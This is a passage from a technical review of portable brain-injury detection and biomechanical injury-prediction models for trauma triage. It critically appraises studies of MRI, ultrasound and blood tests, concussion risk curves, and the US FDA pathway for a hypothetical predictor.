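These tests make gross distortion unlikely, but they are weak evidence about small bleeds. The first used average measures of similarity, which hardly change if one tiny spot disappears. The second divided contrast by noise, so if the network halved the noise and removed 20% of a bleed's contrast, the result would still improve by 60%. The second test also used only images in which someone could already see disease.

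None of the three compared the reconstruction with a CT or hospital MRI scan of the same patient. Radiologists could read both versions of each Swoop scan without knowing the CT result, then count the bleeds the network had hidden and those it had added.

### EMVision's prototype

EMVision, an Australian company, is developing a lighter scanner called First Responder for ambulances and military medics. It sends weak radio signals through the head. Blood and brain tissue respond differently to electric fields, so a bleed changes the signals that come out. Chan, Tiller and colleagues report in *Portable Brain Injury Detection to Support Triage and Evacuation for Suspected TBI* that the prototype weighs less than 25 pounds (11 kg) and gives a result in under five minutes.

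This undated company poster describes an advanced prototype that had not reached validation trials. Crews had tried it with Australia's Royal Flying Doctor Service and in a mobile stroke unit, which tested whether it fits into their work but not whether it finds bleeding. The company expects its algorithms to exceed 90% sensitivity and specificity, based on earlier generations of the technology. The poster gives no results on which injuries the device misses.

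The military needs these devices. Chan and colleagues cite a study of US service members with mild brain injury and no other wounds, 68% of whom were evacuated by helicopter between 2001 and 2018. More than half returned to duty. Many of those flights were probably unnecessary, but only a device that reliably rules out dangerous bleeding could have safely prevented them.

### An ultrasound classifier with a doubtful 98%

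Ultrasound machines are cheaper and much easier to carry than an MRI scanner, but the skull blocks much of the detail. One research method does not need a clear picture because it measures how far brain tissue moves with each heartbeat, typically a few thousandths of a millimetre. Tran, Kuang and Xu (2025), in *Lightweight Classifier for Detecting Intracranial Hemorrhage in Ultrasound Data*, trained several models on these measurements from clinical trials at the University of Washington, with CT as the reference. The best model reached 98% accuracy.

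Each sample is a single heartbeat, represented by 30 measurements of movement and the angle of the probe. The researchers used 70% of the samples for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing, with the same proportion of injured and healthy samples in each set. They do not report the number of patients or samples, or say whether they kept all of a patient's heartbeats in the same set.

Heartbeats from one patient could therefore have entered both the training and the test set. One person's successive heartbeats look very similar, so a model could learn to recognise the patient instead of the bleeding. It would then do well on the test and much worse on new patients. The paper does not establish that this happened, but without a split by patient, its accuracy is weak evidence of how the model would perform on future patients.

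The 98% is also less impressive than it looks. One of the models was right 94.9% of the time while separating the two groups no better than chance, which implies that about 95% of the samples belonged to one group. Injured samples were far more common, according to the paper, so a program that always answered "bleeding" would have been right about 95% of the time.

### Blood tests as an alternative

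A blood test can also help decide who needs a CT scan. Damaged brain cells release two proteins, GFAP and UCH-L1, and a handheld analyser made by Abbott can measure both in whole blood in about 15 minutes. The FDA cleared this version of the test in 2024.

Puccio, McCrea and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-blood point-of-care glial fibrillary acidic protein...*, tested the blood test on 970 adults at 20 US trauma centres. All had a coma score of 13 to 15 and a CT scan, which neuroradiologists read without knowing the blood result. The test flagged 273 of the 283 patients with an injury on CT (96.5%), including all 14 with lesions large enough that they might need surgery. None of the ten patients it missed needed an operation. Specificity was 40.3%, almost the same as Infrascanner's in Uganda.

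The two tests nevertheless have opposite roles. According to *Blood-Based Biomarkers for Improved Characterization of Traumatic Brain Injury*, regulators have approved tests of these proteins to predict a clear CT scan. The blood test's higher sensitivity partly justifies the difference. If 10% of patients have an injury, a negative blood test lowers the risk to about 1%, compared with 2.4% after a negative Infrascanner reading.

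Only 287 of the 970 patients had a negative result, so the test could have spared at most 30% of them a scan. The researchers drew blood a median of 8.1 hours after the injury, and only 70 patients gave a sample within three hours, so the evidence is thinnest for the period when an ambulance crew would want to use the test. Abbott sponsored the study and employed several of the co-authors, although the cutoffs were fixed in advance and the CT readers were independent.

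The study also can't show that doctors would order fewer scans, since everyone had one. *Biomarker role in assessing imaging needs for mild cranial trauma (BRAIN-CT)* describes a randomized trial of this question, with 350 participants planned. Doctors will see the blood result for half of them, and the researchers will compare how many in each group have a CT scan. Many doctors may scan a patient with a worrying history regardless of the blood result.

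### Movement, skill and false reassurance

A result from a still patient in a hospital may not hold in a moving ambulance. BrainScope analyses only the clean parts of its recording, so a restless patient may get no result. The company has tested the device against a military standard for rugged equipment, which is evidence that it is durable enough for the journey but not that its readings will be accurate. Road vibration would also disturb an ultrasound probe, and Tran and colleagues already list the operator's positioning of the probe as a source of error.

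EMVision says its scanner needs no specialised training. That is a reasonable design goal, but in a validation trial, ordinary medics would have to operate the scanner, not company staff. Even the blood test requires some care, because damaging red cells while drawing blood can affect the UCH-L1 result.

Here is what the published accuracy figures would mean for 10,000 patients, 1,000 of whom have a brain injury that CT would show:

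| Test | Injuries missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Infrascanner, for bleeds within its range | 87 | 5,481 |
| BrainScope | 25 | 3,645 |
| Swoop, for bleeding within the brain | 196 | 306 |
| Blood test | 35 | 5,373 |

The studies used different patients and counted different injuries, so their results can't be used to rank the devices. Swoop's missed bleeds may also matter less than they seem to, because a doctor can see when an image is poor and ask for another test, whereas a wrong "negative" from BrainScope looks the same as a correct one.

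The harm from a missed injury depends on what happens next. In a hospital, a doctor who is still worried can order a CT scan an hour later. At a remote clinic or military outpost, a negative result may be the reason a patient isn't evacuated by helicopter, so an error rate that might be acceptable in a hospital could be dangerous there.

A correct negative result can also become wrong. A bleed too small to detect 20 minutes after a fall may be life-threatening by evening, particularly in someone who takes drugs that prevent clotting. The Ugandan and American studies compared one reading with one CT scan, so they can't show how long a negative result remains valid. Medics would need to know this to decide when to repeat the test and how long to watch a patient who seems well.

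## Biomechanical models that predict injury

Infrascanner, BrainScope and Swoop look for signs of an injury in the patient's head. A biomechanical injury predictor starts from the cause instead. It takes the forces on the body, calculates how the tissue deforms, and estimates the injury that follows. For a head injury, the calculation has to cover a chain of five events: something hits the head, the head moves, the brain deforms inside the skull, the deformation damages some of the tissue, and the patient develops symptoms or a dangerous bleed. The evidence for each link comes from different experiments:

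| Link | Main evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Impact to head motion | Crash sensors, dummies, sensors worn by athletes | Most patients weren't wearing a sensor |
| Head motion to strain | Computer simulations, cadaver tests, MRI of volunteers during gentle movement | Nobody can measure strain in a living person's brain during a harmful blow |
| Strain to tissue damage | Animal experiments | Animal brains differ from human ones in size and shape |
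| Tissue damage to outcome | Scans and follow-up of patients | Patients with similar damage can have different symptoms |

No single study covers the whole chain from impact to outcome. Some models, including the most established predictor, estimate the outcome directly from the impact.

### Crash notification

When a car with automatic crash notification has a collision, it sends its sensor readings to a call centre, which can pass them to the ambulance service. General Motors' OnStar is the best-known American example. Software uses the readings to estimate the probability that someone in the car has a severe injury, usually defined as an Injury Severity Score of about 15 or more. This score combines ratings of the worst injuries in different parts of the body.

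In 2008 an expert panel convened by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended a threshold of 20%. Above that probability, the occupants may need a trauma centre. Kononen, Flannagan and Wang (2011), in *Identification and validation of a logistic regression model for predicting serious injuries associated with motor vehicle crashes*, fitted a model to US crash investigations from 1999 to 2008. It uses these inputs:

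- the change in the car's speed during the crash
- the direction of the impact, and whether there was more than one
- seat belt use
- the type of vehicle
- whether anyone in the car was 55 or older, and whether anyone was female

The car can report most of this itself, and a call-centre operator can ask about age and sex. The model had an AUC of 0.84. At the 20% threshold, its sensitivity was 40% and its specificity was 98%. Suppose 1,000 cars crash and 20 of them contain a severely injured person. The model would flag eight of those 20 cars, along with about 20 of the other 980. It would miss 12, which is an undertriage rate of 60%. The national goal is at most 5%.

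This would be unacceptable if ambulance crews relied on the model alone, but they also examine patients. The prediction is useful if it identifies someone whose injuries are not yet obvious, or if it helps dispatchers send the right ambulance before anyone has reached the car.

The 2011 figures come from crashes that investigators examined afterwards, often estimating the change in speed from the damage to the car. A later field test in Michigan used readings that OnStar cars had transmitted and compared the predictions with the occupants' injuries. It covered several hundred crashes, but few caused severe injuries, so its estimate of sensitivity is rough.

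The 2021 US national field triage guideline lists car data that suggest a severe injury as one of several signs of a high-risk crash, along with ejection from the vehicle and a death in the same car. Any of these signs puts a patient in the moderate-risk group, and the crew should preferably take that patient to a trauma centre, though not necessarily one of the highest level. Badly abnormal vital signs or certain visible injuries put a patient in the high-risk group regardless of the car data.

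### How to fit an injury risk curve

The crash model is a form of injury risk curve. To fit one, researchers collect impacts of known severity, record which caused an injury, and find the S-shaped curve that best matches the results. Early curves for the head came from cadavers. According to *Brain Injuries and Biomechanics* (2013), researchers struck cadaver heads with varying force while measuring acceleration and the pressure inside the skull, mainly to predict severe injuries such as fractures. Each test gives only a limit on the force needed to break the skull, because a skull that broke might also have broken under a weaker blow. A curve for concussion needs data from living people, since a cadaver can't lose consciousness.

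Towns, Cecchi and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of Rotational Acceleration for Predicting Concussion*, fitted several such curves to blows that athletes received while wearing mouthguards with motion sensors. The simplest uses only the peak linear acceleration of the head, *a*, measured in multiples of gravity (g):

risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁a))

Fitting the curve means choosing the values of b₀ and b₁ that make the recorded mix of injuries and harmless blows most likely. The published curve gives a 20% risk of concussion at 78.7 g and a 50% risk at 100 g. Those two points imply that b₁ is about 0.065 and b₀ about −6.5, so every extra 10 g nearly doubles the odds of a concussion. The risk is about 2% at 40 g, 7% at 60 g and 79% at 120 g.

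The height of the curve depends on how common concussion is among the blows. About 12 in every 1,000 recorded blows caused one, a rate raised by datasets that contributed only concussions. The researchers therefore lowered the curve to match the rate they assumed for college football, 5.5 per 1,000. A hospital would have to recalibrate the curve before using it, because people who go to an emergency department after hitting their head are a very different group. If one in ten of their blows caused a concussion, the same kind of adjustment would raise the estimated risk for a 60 g blow from 7% to about 60%.

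### Finite element head models

Engineers need a model of the head to calculate how the skull's motion strains the brain. A finite element model divides the skull and brain into many small pieces, each with its own mass and stiffness. Given the motion of the skull, the program calculates the forces between neighbouring pieces, moves each piece slightly, and repeats this for the next fraction of a millisecond. It then calculates strain from the final positions. Researchers often summarise the result as the maximum principal strain, which is the greatest stretch in any direction, and report the level that only 5% of the brain exceeds.

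In these models, turning the head usually deforms the brain much more than moving it in a straight line. The brain is soft but almost impossible to compress, so a skull moving in a straight line pushes the brain along and leaves its shape roughly unchanged. When the skull turns suddenly, the brain lags behind and its layers slide past one another, which engineers call shear. The physicist A.H.S. Holbourn proposed during the Second World War that blows to the head injure the brain through this shear, and later animal experiments supported the idea. Towns and colleagues describe experiments from the 1960s and 1970s in which rapid rotation knocked primates unconscious and damaged nerve fibres throughout their brains, and more recent ones that produced milder injuries in pigs.

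Gabrieli, Vigilante and colleagues (2020) report in *A Multibody Model for Predicting Spatial Distribution of Human Brain Deformation* that a finite element program can take hours to simulate an impact lasting less than a tenth of a second. They built a faster model from weights joined by springs and dampers. Without machine learning, the model's strains differed from the finite element results by an average of 18.4%. Adding machine learning reduced the difference to 9.8% for simple rotations, but it was 16.4% for reconstructed collisions between professional football players.

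All of these errors are differences between one model's output and another's. A model that matched the original perfectly would still reproduce the original's errors, as with a neural network that imitates HeartFlow's simulation.

Gabrieli and colleagues and Towns and colleagues used the same finite element head model, from the Global Human Body Models Consortium. Its developers tested it against measurements of how brain tissue moves in cadavers during violent impacts, which may differ from how living tissue moves. The model represents a man of average size. Bussey, McGeown and Dempsey (2026), in *Sensitivity of brain injury criteria to anthropometric scaling assumptions*, point out that most commercial mouthguard systems also assume an average male head, which may bias the estimated risk for athletes of a different sex or size.

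Building the model from the patient's own scan could remove part of this error. An ordinary scan shows the shape of the brain, but the strain also depends on tissue stiffness, which varies between people and changes with age.

### The neural-operator study of 52 healthy brains

Agarwal, Roy Sarkar and Goswami (2026), in *Multimodal Neural Operators for Real-Time Biomechanical Modelling of Traumatic Brain Injury*, tried to predict how an individual's brain moves without running a slow simulation. They used neural operators, which are networks that learn to turn one whole map into another. The inputs are an MRI scan and the person's age, sex and brain volume, and the output is a map of how far each part of the brain moves.

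The training data came from magnetic resonance elastography, in which a device gently shakes the volunteer's head at a fixed frequency while an MRI scanner records the waves passing through the brain. The 249 scans covered 52 healthy volunteers and frequencies from 20 to 90 vibrations per second. They were made on 3-tesla scanners, which produce much clearer images than a portable low-field machine. The networks also received the frequency and direction of the vibration, so they did not have to infer what was moving the head.

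The researchers trained four network designs on scans from 36 people, used scans from five more to monitor training, and held out the 53 scans from the other 11 for testing. They kept all of a person's scans in the same group, a safeguard that Tran and colleagues did not report for their ultrasound classifier.

The best design was 90.0% accurate, meaning that it correctly predicted the displacement of 90% of voxels (small cubes of the image) on average. The researchers scaled all the displacements so that the full range in the dataset ran from 0 to 1, then counted a voxel as correct if the prediction was within 0.1 of the measured value. The study included no patients, so the 90% figure does not measure diagnostic accuracy.

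That tolerance is generous for voxels that barely move. If displacements across the dataset ranged from −1 mm to 1 mm, the tolerance would be 0.2 mm, and a prediction of no movement would count as correct for a voxel that had moved 0.15 mm. If most voxels moved much less than the extremes, a program that always predicted no movement could score well. The paper compares the four networks with one another but not with a baseline like this, so it's hard to judge how good 90% is.

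### How a smooth prediction hides strain

Predicting injury requires accurate strain, but the study measured only the accuracy of displacement. Strain depends on how sharply displacement changes from one place to the next. Tissue stretches, compresses or shears when neighbouring pieces move by different amounts, so there is no strain if the whole brain moves 1 mm to the left.

Suppose the error in the predicted displacement rises and falls like a wave along a line through the brain. If the wave has height *A* and wavelength *λ*, then

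displacement error = A sin(2πx/λ)

and the strain error is the slope of that wave, which has a peak of 2πA/λ. For an illustrative displacement error of 0.05 mm, this gives:

| Wavelength of the error | Peak displacement error | Peak strain error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 0.05 mm | 3.1% |
| 30 mm | 0.05 mm | 1.0% |
| 100 mm | 0.05 mm | 0.3% |

All three errors would get the same displacement score, but the strain error in the first row is ten times as large as in the last. An error of 3% of the tissue's length is substantial, since Towns and colleagues calculated average strains of only 4% to 9% in the blows that did not cause concussion.

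The design with the best score makes this kind of error likely. Agarwal and colleagues observed that its predictions were visibly too smooth and lost fine detail. The training method encourages this because it penalises large errors heavily. When the network cannot locate a sharp change exactly, predicting a gradual one can reduce the penalty. Smoothing away a ripple 0.05 mm high and 10 mm long barely affects the displacement score but removes a strain of up to 3.1%, possibly in the tissue most at risk.

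Another of the four designs had the opposite fault. It predicted each block of the brain separately, which left small false jumps where the blocks met. A jump of 0.05 mm between points 3 mm apart, the resolution of the original measurements, would appear as 1.7% strain in tissue that had not stretched.

The researchers also tested how much age, sex and brain volume contributed. Without them, the best design was 86.5% accurate, and adding age alone raised this to 89.5%. But every version included the MRI scan, so the experiment doesn't show how much a person's own scan improves the prediction, which is what someone hoping to attach such a model to a scanner would most want to know.

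Gentle vibration also differs from a blow because it is steady and harmless, while a blow is brief and deforms the tissue so much that its stiffness changes. The wider project that supplied the data had also recorded volunteers' brains during short, harmless head rotations, which are closer to an impact, but this study did not use those recordings. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested the networks on injured brains or against clinical outcomes, and they call the use of such models for clinical decisions an open question.

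### The Oxford model for police investigations

Wei, Oldroyd and colleagues (2025), a team led from the University of Oxford, connected simulated impacts to real injuries in *A mechanics-informed machine learning framework for traumatic brain injury prediction*. They designed their model for criminal cases, where the police may know that someone suffered a skull fracture and need to decide whether the punch a witness described could have caused it.

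The model works in two stages. The researchers ran 200 finite element simulations of punches, slaps and blows from hard objects, at speeds of 5 to 15 metres per second, and trained neural networks to reproduce the results, such as the peak stress in the scalp and the peak pressure in the brainstem. They then trained a second program to predict three injuries, using 53 assaults from police reports. Its inputs were the calculated stresses, the description of the blow, and details of the victim and offender.

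The published percentages imply these results:

| | Injured victims identified | Uninjured victims identified | Accuracy | Accuracy of always answering "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skull fracture | 14 of 15 | 36 of 38 | 94% | 72% |
| Loss of consciousness | 13 of 20 | 29 of 33 | 79% | 62% |
| Bleeding inside the skull | 13 of 18 | 29 of 35 | 79% | 66% |

The model missed bleeding, the injury that matters most in triage, in five of the 18 victims who had it. With so few cases, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 47% to 90%.

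The team had no separate cases for testing the finished program. It used fivefold cross-validation, which means dividing the cases into five groups, training on four and testing on the fifth, and repeating this until each group has been the test group. This is a sensible way to use scarce data, but the researchers also used the same 53 cases to choose the program's settings and to select it from several alternatives. Some of those choices probably suited these cases by luck, which would make the results better than they would be on new cases. The risk is greater because the second program had more inputs (61) than there were cases.

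Wei and colleagues argue that the simulations were essential, because accuracy fell to 65% for fractures and 58% for bleeding without the simulated stresses. Both results are worse than always answering "no", which suggests that the comparison program was poor and that beating it is weak evidence for the value of the mechanics. The simulated stresses also add no new facts about a case, since the networks calculate them from the same description of the blow that the comparison program receives. They may still help by putting that description into a more useful form, because a program would struggle to learn from only 53 examples how speed, angle and location combine to load the skull.

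The team estimated the speed of each blow by grading its severity as low, medium or heavy from evidence such as CCTV footage and witness statements, then calculating a speed from that grade and the offender's height and weight. If the person who graded a blow knew that it had broken the victim's skull, they might have been more likely to call it heavy. The estimated speed would then partly reflect the fracture that the model was supposed to predict.

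The Oxford model is a reasonable research tool for questions about assaults, but its 94% figure can't be applied to an emergency department. An investigator already knows the injury and can spend weeks establishing what happened, whereas a triage nurse has minutes to find the injury. Few nurses would know the offender's age, which was among the more important inputs for predicting bleeding. The model also uses one generic head for every victim, so it does not need a scan.

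### Linear and rotational motion in athletes

The mouthguard study measured the head's motion directly. A fitted mouthguard moves with the upper teeth and therefore with the skull, while a sensor clipped to a helmet can shift when the helmet does. Towns and colleagues combined recordings of 3,805 harmless blows and 47 that caused a concussion, from 203 athletes in seven sports, including American and Australian football, rugby and mixed martial arts. The study was published in the *Annals of Biomedical Engineering* on November 9, 2026, according to ABC News' *Hits to center of head are more predictive of concussions for athletes* (2026).

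Linear acceleration was a better predictor than rotational acceleration, the rate at which the head's turning speed changes. The researchers had expected the opposite, in line with Holbourn's theory. They judged each measurement by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises the share of alarms that are correct at every level of sensitivity. This suits rare outcomes better than the ordinary AUC, which can make false alarms look unimportant when most blows are harmless. Linear acceleration scored 0.65 and rotational acceleration 0.36, while random guessing would have scored 0.01.

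When one model used both measurements, an increase of one standard deviation in linear acceleration multiplied the odds of concussion by 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 3.6). The same increase in rotational acceleration multiplied the odds by 1.3 (0.81 to 1.9), so rotational acceleration may have added nothing to the prediction.

The difference in overall scores was statistically significant, but the test set contained only about eight concussions, judging by the reported sensitivities. At the chosen thresholds, linear acceleration identified three of them and rotational acceleration identified two. The difference between the odds ratios of 2.3 and 1.3 was not statistically significant.

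Mixed martial arts fighters take many blows in quick succession, so the researchers assumed that the blow with the highest rotational acceleration had caused the concussion. This assumption should have favoured rotational acceleration in five of the 47 cases. Linear acceleration still did better, which makes the result more convincing.

### The case for rotation

The same study contains good evidence that rotation matters. Rotational velocity, or how fast the head turns, improved the prediction. In a model that combined it with linear acceleration, the two were about equally important, with odds ratios of 2.2 and 2.1.

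The reason may be the short duration of the blows. The brain takes about 40 milliseconds to swing back and forth once inside the skull. If a blow ends much sooner than that, the brain has hardly begun to respond, and its deformation depends much more on how fast the skull ends up turning than on how abruptly it reached that speed. Most of the recorded blows were this short. Gabrieli and colleagues also found that strain in their simulations depended mainly on peak rotational velocity. Rotational acceleration can therefore be a poor predictor in these athletes even if rotation causes the damage.

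According to Europa Press' *Cuestionan 85 años de teoría sobre las conmociones cerebrales* (2026), the team thinks rotational acceleration might matter more in longer events such as whiplash. This exception is important for trauma care because whiplash is common in car crashes. David Camarillo, the study's senior researcher, also told the agency that nearly every real collision involves both kinds of motion, and that the results do not show that rotation is harmless.

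Measurement error could also have made rotational acceleration a weaker predictor. The mouthguards record rotational velocity, and for most of them the researchers calculated acceleration from how quickly the velocity changed, which amplifies any noise in the recording.

Towns and colleagues used the recorded head motions to calculate strain in a finite element model of the head. The average strains were far higher in the concussions than in the harmless blows. In the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that connects the two halves of the brain, the average was 48%. But strain was among the worst of the 12 predictors they tested. If strain causes the injury and the model calculates it correctly, strain should predict concussion better than the raw motion of the head does. Either the simulation adds more error than information, perhaps because it uses the same average head for everyone,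 or concussion depends on something other than peak strain. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

The researchers tested their models separately on four concussions in athletes under 14, and none of the models detected any of them. The children's peak acceleration averaged 19.7 g, compared with 68.3 g for the older athletes' concussions, and the simplest model raised an alarm only above 78.7 g. Four cases are too few to set a threshold for children, but enough to show that the adult threshold is unsafe for them. Only three of the 47 concussions were in women or girls.

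Two members of the team, including Camarillo, are also affiliated with SoftShox, a company that makes liquid-filled helmet padding. In laboratory tests at a medium impact speed, the padding cut the predicted risk of concussion from 26.7% to 13.4%, mainly by reducing linear acceleration. A risk curve that gives more weight to linear acceleration therefore makes the product look better. A team with no stake in the padding should repeat the analysis, although this commercial interest doesn't invalidate the mouthguard data. Christine Greiss, a brain injury physician who was not involved, told ABC News the evidence was important but still early.

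For triage, the choice between linear and rotational motion may matter less than the choice of outcome. The study predicts concussion, but a doctor deciding who needs an urgent scan is mainly worried about bleeding, which the analysis did not include as an outcome. Only ten of the athletes' concussions involved a loss of consciousness.

### The missing impact

Each of these models starts with a description of the blow or the resulting motion. A modern car records its change in speed, the athletes wore sensors, and the volunteers' heads moved at a frequency set by a machine. Emergency staff rarely know the force or direction of the blow. They may have only a witness's account, a bruise, and the height of the stairs the patient fell down.

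Schroder, Lawrence and colleagues (2021), in *A Machine Learning Enhanced Mechanistic Simulation Framework for Functional Deficit Prediction*, show how little this information narrows the possibilities. They recruited 18 patients from an emergency department in Oxford and selected nine whose injury had a single, clear mechanism suited to modelling. Experts used forensic methods to reconstruct each impact from medical notes and conversations with patients and witnesses.

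One of the nine was an 83-year-old man who had fallen from the roof of a two-storey house with nobody watching. In a free fall of 7.3 metres, his head would have hit the ground at 12 metres per second. But he had broken his hip, so his leg may have taken much of the force first. The researchers concluded that his head hit the ground at between 2.24 and 12 metres per second. Because kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, the energy at the top of that range is nearly 29 times that at the bottom.

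The team estimated the minimum speed from the man's broken cheekbone, by looking up the force needed to break that bone and calculating the speed that would produce it. This is legitimate when reconstructing an accident, but it would be circular in a triage tool, because the injury to be predicted would have to be one of the inputs.

The direction of impact was also uncertain. A horse kicked a 70-year-old woman in the abdomen and head, and she fell backwards and hit her head on the ground. A van's wing mirror struck a pedestrian and knocked them to the ground. A model of either case has to assume which blow caused the injury or simulate both, because the brain would deform differently under each blow.

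Schroder and colleagues suggest that doctors could also run their model in reverse, estimating the speed of the impact from changes in brain activity on a specialised MRI scan. That might help an investigator, but an emergency doctor would still have to detect the damage before the model could estimate the speed.

HeartFlow can estimate its missing input, blood flow, from the patient's anatomy, but a head injury model cannot similarly estimate from anatomy how hard the head hit the ground. A developer could instead simulate every plausible impact and report a range of risks. Suppose the man's head experienced 25 g at the lowest speed and acceleration rises in proportion to speed. At the highest speed, his head would have experienced about 134 g. The athletes' curve would then put his risk of concussion anywhere from under 1% to 90%, and a sharper brain scan would not narrow that range.

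## What a biomechanical predictor on a portable scanner would have to show

Software that predicts injury by combining a portable scan with a biomechanical model is still at the research stage. Suppose an American company builds such a product for head injuries. A medic scans the patient with a portable MRI scanner and describes the impact, for example as a fall down six stairs onto the back of the head. The software builds a model of the patient's head, simulates the impacts that fit the description, and estimates the risk of a brain injury that needs urgent care. The product and the stopping points suggested for it below are hypothetical, but the laws and studies are real.

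### Two intended uses

The company could sell the software for either of two purposes:

- **Transfer advice.** The patients are adults with a coma score of 13 to 15 at a clinic without a CT scanner. A high result supports sending the patient to a hospital with CT and brain surgeons. A low result must not change what the clinician would have done anyway.
- **Ruling out CT.** The patients are similar but are already in an emergency department. A low result means the doctor can leave out the CT scan.

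Suppose 440 of 10,000 patients have a significant bleed and the software misses 88 of them, a sensitivity of 80%. If the software only advises on transfer, clinicians still use their own judgment for those 88, as they would have without it, and some of the other 352 may reach a surgeon sooner. The FDA accepted similar reasoning for Viz.ai's stroke alert. If the software rules out CT, those 88 patients don't get the scan that would have found the bleed, and they may be sent home. Ruling out CT therefore requires much stronger evidence of sensitivity than advising on transfer.

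The safety argument for transfer advice depends on clinicians ignoring low results. A medic who sees "2% risk" may well cancel the helicopter. The company could display only high results, but the medic would soon learn that a blank screen means a low one.

### If the scan already shows the injury

The main objection to the product is that it may be redundant. When a bleed is visible on the scan, a doctor or image-reading software can find it without simulating the fall. The prediction is useful only if it finds damage that the scan doesn't show or identifies patients who will deteriorate later.

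Pisică, Mikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The CBI-M framework for characterization of traumatic brain injury*, show how much doctors can already predict. The framework is a proposed successor to the labels "mild", "moderate" and "severe". It describes an injury by clinical signs, blood biomarkers, imaging and modifiers, which include age, medical history, low oxygen and whether the injury happened at low speed. The researchers applied it to 4,509 patients in a mainly European study and 2,552 in an American one. These are the AUCs as they added each kind of information (European study first):

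| Outcome | Clinical signs | Plus blood tests | Plus CT | Plus modifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury visible on CT | 0.76 / 0.71 | 0.90 / 0.87 | (left out) | 0.90 / 0.88 |
| Major cranial surgery within 72 hours | 0.78 / 0.87 | 0.80 / 0.89 | 0.93 / 0.98 | 0.93 / 0.98 |
| Death within 6 months | 0.83 / 0.86 | 0.88 / 0.92 | 0.90 / 0.93 | 0.92 / 0.95 |
| Impaired quality of life at 6 months | 0.57 / 0.50 | 0.62 / 0.60 | 0.62 / 0.62 | 0.67 / 0.70 |

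The modifiers didn't improve the model for surgery once it had the signs, blood tests and CT. This is only weak evidence against biomechanics, because a yes-or-no label for low speed contains far less information than a simulation would. Surgeons also use the CT scan to decide whether to operate, which partly explains why CT predicts surgery so well. Still, an AUC of 0.98 leaves very little for any new predictor to add.

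The software could add more at a clinic without CT. With signs and blood tests alone, the AUC for surgery was 0.80 in one study and 0.89 in the other. The blood samples were taken a median of 13 and 16 hours after the injury, so a test in the first hour might perform differently. A radiologist reading a portable scan without the software could make up some of what is lost without CT. The company would therefore have to compare its software with a combination of the signs, the blood test and a radiologist's reading of the same portable scan, because beating the signs alone would show only that the scan was useful.

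Quality of life was hard to predict even with all the predictors included. Damage too subtle to show on CT may be one reason, so a strain map might improve the prediction. But predicting quality of life at six months doesn't help a medic decide whom to evacuate by helicopter.

Later deterioration is more relevant to urgent care, but it is rare. Kudu, Altun and colleagues (2025), in *Validating the falls decision rule*, followed 800 people aged 65 or over in Türkiye for 42 days after a fall from standing height or a similar low height. Of the 498 whose first CT showed no bleeding, four (0.8%) had a bleed later. At that rate, a study would need about 12,500 patients with no bleeding on the first scan to include 100 who bleed later.

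Some of these bleeds may also have little to do with the force of the blow. The rule that Kudu and colleagues tested missed one patient, who had kidney disease and was taking both an antiplatelet drug and an anticoagulant. A model of the impact would not account for the disease or the drugs. A doctor can detect deterioration by examining the patient again, and *Clinical Assessment on Days 1–14 for the Characterization of Traumatic Brain Injury* recommends following patients' progress over the first two weeks.

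The best recent evidence for predicting bleeds from the impact comes from *Risk stratification for significant acute traumatic intracranial hemorrhage in older adults* (Dubucs, Even and colleagues, 2026), which studied 1,620 people aged 65 or over who had a CT scan after hitting their head in a ground-level fall. Of those with a visible scalp injury, 7.6% had a significant bleed, compared with 2.7% of those with a visible forehead injury, so where the head hits the ground evidently matters. But a nurse can see a scalp wound without a simulation, so the company would have to show that its calculation adds predictive value beyond the wound's location.

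### The likely US route

Because the software analyses a medical image, it is a device. It has no obvious predicate, so De Novo classification is the likely route. The GFAP and UCH-L1 blood test took that route in 2018, which shows that a test used to rule out the need for CT does not automatically require premarket approval. The FDA could still require premarket approval if it doubted that special controls would keep missed injuries acceptably rare.

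The law requires reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness but doesn't prescribe a sequence of studies. In guidance that covers both routes, the FDA recommends considering benefit and risk from the design stage onward. From a pre-submission, the company would learn early what each intended use might require. If it could not afford the study the FDA wanted for ruling out CT, that would be the time to drop that use.

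The cardiology review *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* offers a reasonable template for the order of studies, with six stages from development on old data to monitoring after release. This product would also need checks of its physics and its scanner, which make sense to do first because they are inexpensive.

### Checking the simulation

Following the FDA's non-binding credibility guidance, the company would check that the software solves its equations correctly, then compare the simulated brain motion with motion recorded in volunteers and cadavers.

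Vague descriptions of the impact are likely to be a bigger problem than the equations. In the study by Dubucs and colleagues, 24% of patients had no visible mark on the head, and doctors could not establish why 25% had fallen. The company could collect several hundred real descriptions from emergency records, simulate every impact compatible with each one, and count the patients for whom the advice stays the same throughout. The man who fell from a roof in Oxford would fail this test, because his possible impacts ranged from almost harmless to very dangerous. The company should stop if more than a fifth of patients fail.

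The company should also rerun the simulation with an average head model in place of each patient's own. If the advice hardly changed, the scan would add little to the simulation, and the company would have little reason to build a model from it.

### Rules for studies in patients

The next stages involve living patients, so US rules on investigational devices apply. eCFR's *Investigational Device Exemptions* sets them out as 21 CFR 812. They divide studies into three groups:

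| Category | Example for this product | Legal requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt diagnostic study | Running the software on scans that hospitals took anyway | Labelling rules for the test, but no FDA application under these rules |
| Study without significant risk | Taking an extra portable scan and hiding the result | Approval by an ethics committee, an investigational label, consent, monitoring and records |
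| Significant-risk study | Letting doctors leave out CT after a low result | The FDA's approval of an application before the study begins, as well as ethics approval |

A diagnostic study is exempt only if it is noninvasive, takes no risky samples and does not deliberately put energy into the patient. Doctors must also confirm the diagnosis with an established test. An MRI scan puts energy into the patient through radio waves and changing magnetic fields. This would not matter if the scanner were already cleared and the researchers kept to its cleared use. But the FDA cleared Swoop for situations where a full examination is impractical. A study that also gives participants a hospital scan arguably goes beyond that use, as would a study in an ambulance.

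A device poses significant risk if it could seriously harm participants, whether because it is an implant, sustains life, is important for diagnosing or treating disease, or could harm them in some other way. Finding a brain bleed is clearly important for diagnosis, so the category depends on what people in the study do with the result. A patient could die if a low result cancels their CT scan, which can't happen if the study hides the results from clinicians.

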